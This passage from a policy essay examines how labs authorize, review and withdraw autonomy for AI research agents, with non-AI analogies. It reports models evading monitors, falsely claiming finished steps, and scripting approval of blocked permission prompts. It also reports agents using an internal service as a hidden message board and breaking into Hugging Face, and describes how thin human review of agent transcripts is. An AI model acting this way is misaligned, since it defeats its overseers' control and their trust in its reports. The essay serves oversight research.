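A yearly review could also loosen the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the same memorandum is meant to speed up the military's use of AI. Five days later, a Senate committee backed a defence bill that emphasises human judgment and responsibility but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

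### Which pathogen experiments need a review

In 2011 two research teams with American government funding made a deadly bird flu virus spread between mammals. Supporters of such gain-of-function research hope it will help predict and prepare for pandemics, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one. In October 2014, after unrelated safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. One institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

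The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review. NIH and other funding agencies in the department had to refer a proposal if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The term covered pathogens that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, and that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent. The department weighed the risks and benefits before the agency could fund the work.

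Very little research reached this review. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) identified two reviewed awards for making such pathogens more transmissible. GAO also found that the department had set no standard for "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret the phrase differently. No other federal department set up a comparable review.

Two reviews might be the right number if such experiments are rare, and supporters of the policy argued that they were. Outsiders can't check, because the department did not publish how many proposals agencies had referred or researchers had withdrawn. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department reported the number of higher-risk projects to other federal bodies but not more widely. By December 2025 the department had not acted on GAO's recommendation to define the term.

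Scientists disagreed about whether one project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology met the definition. Researchers put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus, and found that the altered virus could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause and the 2017 review should both have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH, which was funding the research, decided that neither policy applied, so the department's reviewers never had a decision to make.

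A broader policy, which applied regardless of which pathogen researchers started with, was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House missed its September deadline for the new policy. A former NIH adviser who had reviewed the drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared in July 2026.

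The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must first review research that could only potentially have such an outcome. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. Researchers can no longer avoid review by choosing an organism that isn't on the list, but they have more room to argue about what "could potentially" happen.

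The policy also makes it easier to check a decision not to refer a project. The lead researcher has to state in writing whether the work falls under the definitions, the institution certifies the application under penalty of law, and the funding agency checks the result. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the statements that no review is needed. If it audited that share at random, it would have a 25% chance of checking any given wrong statement and a 68% chance of checking at least one of four. A lab could similarly audit a sample of the changes its teams considered too small for a checkpoint.

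Meanwhile, flagged projects remain paused until NIH issues detailed requirements. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the wider suspension will end once agencies have published guidance and the independent review body exists. It gives agencies 120 days to publish the guidance, a period that would have ended in November, although it also mentions 180 days. So for more than a year after the suspension began, researchers could not get permission, however safe their work was, because the body that would grant it did not exist. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the restrictions could weaken preparation for outbreaks. An AI lab that wants its default-off rule to be more than a ban needs to appoint approvers before the rule takes effect.

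### Utah's count of patients

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that loosens oversight after a set number of cases. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

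| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approve every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101–500 | Review the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Check a weekly sample |

The main pressure is to save physicians' time, and mistakes with acne cream are rarely dangerous, so this is an easier test than a shuttle launch. It is also too early to judge the results.

An advantage of counting cases over setting a date is that the AI can't reach its 101st patient until physicians have approved prescriptions for the first 100, whereas 90 days can pass without anyone reviewing the work. The count also determines how low an error rate the evidence can support. If physicians found no serious errors in 100 independent cases, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 3%, and after 500 cases, below 0.6%. Those limits may be good enough for acne treatments, but not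 for rare failures that do great damage.

A rule based only on patient numbers would loosen physicians' oversight even if they had to correct 20 of the first 100 prescriptions. A lab that borrowed the idea should therefore set a maximum error rate for each stage and count only the cases that people have finished reviewing. Nolla's AI has to wait for patients, but research agents could launch their next 400 experiments in an afternoon and reach the final stage before anyone had looked at the results.

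## How AI companies have used and changed their own checkpoints

Unlike Nolla Health, which needed Utah's approval before its AI could prescribe anything, AI companies that automate their own research mostly need only their own approval, under rules that they wrote and can rewrite. Much of the record comes from Anthropic because it has published more than three years of such rules and decisions.

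### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This was a company-wide default-off rule, because Anthropic would have to stop if it lacked those safeguards.

Anthropic first loosened the rule in October 2024. Until then, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. According to the policy's changelog, that ability became a "checkpoint", which triggered only more testing and faster preparation. The company had concluded that the ability, at the level it originally considered, did not require the stricter safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research.

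Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then need security good enough to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and the company would then need security against state-backed attackers.

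In this version, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It also committed to a new in-depth assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. Similarly, in July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. Neither company held its model back, and neither decision was about automated research. But both companies took on extra work because the evidence was inconclusive, which is how a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer should operate.

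Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic gave competition from rivals as its main reason, but conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It also argued that nobody could yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without regulation.

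Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind later, so the board member's image also describes what the company gave up. A pause by one company would hurt it badly and might make nobody safer. This argument about rivals still has force, but it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

The new wording also moved the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, a model was treated as having crossed the threshold unless Anthropic could show otherwise. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it once Anthropic determined that the model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. When the evidence is unclear, only the older wording calls for more safeguards. This is an inference from the two texts, and Anthropic did not state it as an aim.

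Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February, the same day Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was significantly more capable than anything it had released. Nothing on record establishes that the company dropped its promise in order to get the model into use, although the timing raises that suspicion. The board had to approve the policy, so the revision was presumably under way well before that day. The old policy might not have prevented the model's use either. At AI R&D-4, it required only security that Anthropic already had and a written case of a kind the company had just produced for the previous model.

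### Deciding whether a model had crossed the line

That previous model was Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, while version 2.2 still applied. Anthropic had built tests with "rule-out" scores, and a model scoring below them clearly fell short of AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. It got 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 threshold that the tests' designer had chosen by judgment, according to Anthropic's February Risk Report.

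Tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. According to the model's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release, Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether three months of better tooling could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic reports that none of the 16 thought so. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

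The unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the 16 respondents first gave a more worrying answer and the company followed up only with those five. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so every respondent could have believed that the chance was 40%. The questionnaire also included a statement that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure.

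Anthropic's decision that Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold made little practical difference, because the company met the threshold's requirements anyway. After an earlier model, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report to the AI R&D-4 standard for each more capable successor, so that it would not have to rely on subjective judgments of capability. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, which also had the required security. This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous threshold, but it works only while the requirements are not too burdensome.

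In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to go ahead with the release after its tests stopped working, but thought every other company's system was worse. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but predicted that the process would not reliably produce the right decision for a later one. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and that outside testers had only days with each.

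In April Anthropic had to make the decision again, now under version 3.0, for Mythos Preview. The model beat top human performance on all the older research tests, so the company stopped counting them as evidence. In a new survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but this time it did not.

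Without follow-up, about five of 16 staff gave a worrying answer in February and about five of 18 did in April. Anthropic regarded Mythos Preview as a much bigger jump than most of its releases, yet the survey results barely changed between the two models, so the survey can't be sensitive.

The company also tried a new measure. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single score for each model and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the comparison began. Anthropic had described this measure as a way to rule out acceleration caused by AI, since there could be none if progress had not sped up at all. Progress had sped up, so the company had to explain why AI was not responsible. It gave four reasons:

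- The people involved said in interviews that the advances came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- The measure looks backwards, so any acceleration would be the work of earlier models and not of Mythos Preview.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much of a boost, partly because experiments also need computing power.
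- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself shrank when somebody followed them up.

These arguments are reasonable, and the fourth shows that somebody checked. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admitted that it could not substantiate them publicly because the research is secret, though it gave outside reviewers more detail.

The decision rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, particularly senior ones. Anthropic called this an informed judgment whose basis was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others, and it held the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the same officer also helps approve deployments and, with the chief executive, proposes policy changes. At NASA, the booster manager who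 could both impose and waive a launch constraint waived it six times in a row. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's officer has a duty to uphold the policy and its board must approve any change to it, but a great deal still depends on one person.

| Decision, 2026 | What the tests showed | What settled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Rule-out scores roughly reached | Staff impressions and a survey of 16 | Not crossed |
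| Mythos Preview, April | Older tests beaten, progress 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast | The Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment, interviews and a survey of 18 | Not crossed, with less confidence |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Not decisive | The company's assessment, which it called uncertain | Not crossed |
| The company as a whole, 10 November | Overall rate of progress | Expectations about future models | Threshold met |

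Anthropic's verbal ratings of risk have even less effect on what happens next. In June the company corrected a system card whose summary rated the risk from misalignment "low" while the body rated it "very low", according to the card's list of changes (Anthropic 2026). The error had no practical consequence, because version 3.0 does not attach different duties to the two ratings.

### An argument with an expiry condition

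One part of the February Risk Report is closer to an expiring permission. The company argues that its models would not commit serious sabotage, and the report lists conditions under which that argument might no longer hold for a new model. One is that the new model was trained with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Another is that it scores above 60% on a test of covert sabotage. The argument also needs review if fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what the model does in a risky setting.

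One condition addresses research automation directly. Anthropic says the argument weakens if a model does nearly all the important work in some critical area of safety or security research and no human expert regularly reviews that work in enough depth to spot serious problems. A team could meet this condition without any new model if its experts reviewed less of the work.

Setting such limits before seeing the next model is consistent with experimental evidence that stopping rules work better when fixed in advance. But crossing a limit undermines the safety argument without ending anyone's permission to use the model. The invented lab could end permission too, by having its agents' compute budget expire whenever the safety argument behind it no longer holds.

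### Twenty-four hours before internal use

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so quickly in training that the company introduced a checkpoint. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in agent tools such as Claude Code.

Specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models used that time to run about a dozen quick assessments. They ran the model on a week of real requests staff had sent to coding agents, tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers in a trained model), and checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. They combined the results into one recommendation. Research leaders reviewed it, and the company lifted the block.

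The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but it found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have finished steps it had made up. The reviewers recommended going ahead anyway. Anthropic's account does not mention a pass mark, so it is hard to know what result would have led them to say no.

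The company acknowledged that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, when staff were already using the model under monitoring. In one case, an early version tried to start a second agent that could skip permission prompts. The tools blocked this, so it started the agent with normal permissions and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever a prompt appeared.

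Anthropic said the short window had drawn attention to the most blatant failures. It also found that its automated testers struggled to imitate very long sessions, and that a small test group could not reproduce the variety of real use. The rarity of some failures also seems to limit what reviewers can catch. During internal use, the company saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one such attempt, reviewers would need about 30,000 responses from equally realistic work, and they would still have to recognise it. For the clearly dishonest behaviour, which was at least fifty times rarer, they would need 1.5 million.

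A longer review would help, but much of this evidence can come only from use. That favours a short, limited first permission, followed by a second decision once records exist. Anthropic held one review to decide whether anybody could use the model. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says staff later came to use it "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction than we gave prior models", but the company described no comparable review of how much freedom to give it.

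Anthropic still judged the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it with rehearsals and more realistic tests. The company showed restraint by keeping its best model idle for the 24 hours while competitors worked. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, called the review an important detail that others had overlooked.

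### The decision that came out "no"

None of these threshold decisions stopped Anthropic's researchers from using a model, and neither did the company's announcement in November that it had met the threshold.

The clearest refusal was Anthropic's decision in April not to make Mythos Preview generally available to customers, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave up sales by offering the model only to selected partners for defensive security work. It said its scaling policy did not require this decision.

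This shows that the company can refuse something profitable even when no threshold requires it to. The case is better evidence for trusting its leaders' judgment than for relying on formal checkpoints. It also fits a less flattering explanation. A public release would have given strangers a dangerous tool, with damage that everyone could see and trace to the company, whereas the risks of internal use are less visible and the benefits go directly into the next model.

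### Who approves the daily work

Most decisions about agents never reach a chief executive. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the agent's work as a whole, which may be a better use of their attention. Most of these users were customers, whose habits may differ from those of AI researchers.

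*Atria Dawn* (2026) gives a closer view of research. Its authors, in a project led from Fudan University in Shanghai, trained a large AI model with heavy use of agents, and then studied their own work. They collected 769 task records from 56 participants, and found that people kept most of the final decisions:

| Type of decision | Final choice by a person |
|---|---|
| Goals or scope | 93.4% |
| Methods or parameters | 85.5% |
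| Criteria for accepting the work | 81.9% |

In 55.4% of the decisions about methods, an agent proposed an option and a person selected it. In only about 30%, a person selected an option that a person had proposed. Agents' proposals led to only 16.9% of the goals. People were still deciding where the project was going, but they were mostly choosing methods from what the agents suggested.

Meanwhile, agents did more work for each prompt. Among 22 participants, the median rose from 11.0 actions per prompt on 7 August 2026 to 28.5 by 4 September. The spread between participants also widened, so some people's agents were working with much less supervision than others'.

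Participants reported substantive revisions to 56.5% of the agents' main outputs, so they were not simply approving the work. Of the tasks that ran into trouble, 76% moved forward because a person stepped in, usually to supply context or find the fault. Only 1% of main outputs went unused, but this high acceptance rate is less worrying given how often people sent work back first.

The 93.4% figure is harder to interpret because it relies on participants' own reports of who made each decision. In Anthropic's experiment with data analysts, people who had followed an agent's lead often regarded the result as their own. Someone who accepts the only option offered may also count as having made the final choice. *Atria Dawn* itself warns that each decision now rests on more agent work than one person can inspect closely.

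Many of the researchers also ran their agents in modes that skip permission prompts, so that long jobs would not stall. The authors write that "convenience, rather than any deliberate allocation of authority" set the limits. Each researcher could switch the prompts off alone, so no one had to decide that the agents should have broad authority. This is a documented example of the gradual handover that checkpoints are meant to catch.

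### How little people read

At the largest companies, people see only a very small part of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculated the share for Anthropic's most-used internal platform from two published figures. Monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, which is one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total is between 50 and 100 million. People read about 50 of these, or one in every one to two million. At OpenAI, monitoring software passed on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of coding agents' work for review.

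Having people read only a small share of transcripts is not negligent in itself, because the software is supposed to find the ones worth reading. But it makes people almost entirely dependent on the software. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious problem, Anthropic would have at least 5,000 of them a week, and someone who read 50 transcripts at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. If the software misses a type of problem, human readers will very probably miss it too.

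Speed is a separate constraint. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear. People would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster.

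Outside experts have tested the monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting faults in real records of agents' work. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the stages in which AI summarises flagged transcripts and people read them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

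### What companies can leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and their admissions are more credible than their reassurances. Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing that its 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour or that its tests had stopped working. But its conclusion that AI did not cause the recent acceleration suits the company and depends on interviews that outsiders can't read.

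Independent review has helped, but the company has set its terms. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR hopes to end such vetoes. The review, which covered Opus 4.6, also came late. It began on 6 March, ten days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, and by the time METR delivered it on 27 April, Opus 4.6 was no longer the company's most capable model. METR later studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the parties dropped a planned check from that study of how much computing power goes to safety.

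AI systems also help produce the record. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, Claude searched internal reports for examples of the model's failures and summarised them. People then checked the examples it had found, which let them catch wrong examples but not find any that Claude had missed.

Refusals are probably the largest gap in the public record. Companies publish their reasons for releasing a model, but a manager who turns down a request for more agent autonomy has no reason to publish that decision. The lack of published refusals is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many such requests its approvers received, how many they rejected or how long they spent on each. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell whether agents gained more freedom because approvers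 kept agreeing to it or because no approval was required.

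## Whether an authorization can be withdrawn once a lab depends on it

Someone may later want to take back some of the agents' freedom. By then the lab may depend on the agents, in the sense that it can no longer practically do the work without them. Stopping them would then do more harm, so an approver who would have refused a permission at the start might reasonably leave it in place a year later. If the lab becomes dependent enough, the approver will still have the formal authority to revoke the permission but won't be able to use it in practice.

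### How dependence forms

When a lab comes to depend on an authorization, people's jobs change first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny put Anthropic on the third step, where people manage agents by exception, and said the company was pushing toward the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents. A team that works this way will presumably hire people who are good at directing agents, and after a while few of its members will have run an experiment by hand.

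Meanwhile, labs are accumulating more code than people read. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, recalled that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier, and saw no real choice now but to have a second copy of the model read the first one's output. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only three remarks, but they come from people who work where automation has gone furthest. If their labs revoked the agents' permissions, staff would have to learn their own codebase before they could take over the work.

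The lab then starts to plan on having the agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect agents to develop their own successors without people sometime between 2027 and 2028. A company with that goal needs agents to do more every quarter and has no slack in its schedule for a quarter in which they do less.

Competition makes an authorization even harder to withdraw. A lab that gives up its agents while its rivals keep theirs doesn't return to its old competitive position, because the rivals have advanced in the meantime. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause, and a lab could give the same reason for keeping almost any authorization.

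### What the figures measure

By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, agents would be doing 5.7 of every 6.7 days of work, or 85%. The true share is probably lower, since agents repeat work and pursue ideas that nobody would pay a person to try.

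OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price, and the price of the agents' time doesn't measure the value of their work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, which shows how a lab's dependence could still grow. While the waits exist, people are used to answering and the lab plans for the delays. If the lab removed every wait and restored them all a year later, a session's output could fall by 80%, though only to its original level.

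These numbers count what agents do when they are available, so they don't directly measure dependence. A direct measure would show what people could do without the agents, how well and with how much effort. Neither company appears to have published one.

### Lost skill

Medicine has some evidence on what happens when people go back to working without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

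This was an observational study, and the centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period if those with AI are included. Tired doctors or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The doctors may also have lost vigilance rather than skill, in which case they might recover quickly once the AI was permanently removed. Still, three months is about the length of the invented lab's 90-day permission, so by the first renewal it might be too late to find out what the staff could do before they used AI.

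Other skills may never form if people learn their jobs with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who just had it write the code. The worry for a lab is that in five years, when today's senior engineers have left, replacements who learned the job with AI may not be able to review agents' work.

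### What OpenAI suspended after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in July 2026, and its restart after the first stop went badly. On 4 July, agents caused an outage by overloading Artifactory, the internal service from which models install software packages. The security team closed one route of attack, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

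Agents had been using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach the internet. An internal team had noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Agents had created a new board by 8 July, the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as complete, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. On this evidence, a restart needs a checkpoint at least as much as an initial authorization does, and the approver needs to know why the work stopped.

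The second suspension went further. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, quarantined the internal model behind most of the attack, and held back its largest planned training run. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* says it was narrower than the word "pause" implies. On 26 August the largest run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones, but some other research was slowly resuming.

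OpenAI now requires software to monitor a model's written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

OpenAI also introduced a small default-off rule. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the agents to keep running. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI says that staff still have to carry it out and that fully autonomous shutdown is a later goal.

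In a separate case, OpenAI took a model away from its own staff, then restored limited access under new controls. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the first controls were intentionally conservative and that OpenAI later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. Of these cases, this comes closest to withdrawing a research agent, and OpenAI could probably tolerate it because staff could go back to an older model. The adjustment may have been sensible, but repeated adjustments could restore the original permission without anyone deciding to restore it.

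### What Anthropic suspended

Anthropic says it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it started reviewing their transcripts, after finding signs that Claude may have reached the real internet. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains. By the end of August the tests were running again and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still awaited human review. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the main condition for resuming was software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

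The company had paused for longer in April, before any of the incidents became public. It was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, so it froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those environments and required each repaired one to pass a new review before returning. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before going back.

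A lab in a close race can therefore stop part of its own production line for a month. In the new reviews, however, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

In October Anthropic cut live internet access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of this happened in ordinary internal use, but the suspension covers only evaluations. Anthropic does not appear to have announced what it lost by suspending access or when access will return. The main loss is probably realism, since a test on a copy of the web reveals less about how a model behaves on the real one. A lab can give that up fairly easily, but cutting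 off the agents that do its research would be much more disruptive.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies paused parts of their work but "neither is stopping". The companies say they suspended tests, training runs, web access and one model. Neither reports withdrawing coding agents in general from its researchers, even for a week.

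### The government's break with Claude

The Pentagon is a better test of dependence because it had built Claude into several systems and had no second model ready. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in a post on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, but allowed a six-month phase-out. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

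The war with Iran began the day after the president's post. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military used to help plan strikes, was reportedly still running Claude. In the first week of the war, the Pentagon formally declared Claude a significant risk to its supply chain. Either the Pentagon depended too heavily on Claude to stop using it at once, or it considered the danger less urgent than the declaration implied.

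The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". The BBC reported on 5 October, about a month after the 180-day limit, that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. iNews24, a Korean news site that summarised the BBC report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

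It is hard to tell how much the change disrupted the department's work. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, and that Palantir's technology chief saw no operational impact. But Palantir sells the ability to switch models, and Michael, who said that users preferred the new ones, was defending the department's own decision. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, but blamed the limits of the military's platform, where users can't build agents, rather than the change of supplier.

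The lawsuits have taken longer than the phase-out. The government had designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws:

- In the California case, a federal judge stopped the government from enforcing the ban outside defence work, so other agencies could keep using Claude, as MeriTalk reported in April. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the evidence behind the designation "slim", and the court set it aside on 27 August.
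- In Washington, a federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

A mistaken withdrawal can also become hard to undo. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote in late November that the full court would probably grant it. But the Pentagon has already replaced Claude and has no obvious reason to rebuild its systems even if Anthropic wins.

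The Pentagon's experience shows that an organisation can end its dependence on a particular model in about seven months, even during a war. But it replaced one company's AI with another's. A lab that ended its agents' autonomy would hand the work back to people, which the Pentagon never attempted.

### Withdrawals ordered from outside

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Twenty-two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It found the cars unsafe for the public and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The state's utilities commission, which had let Cruise charge for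 rides at all hours eleven weeks before the suspension, also withdrew its permission.

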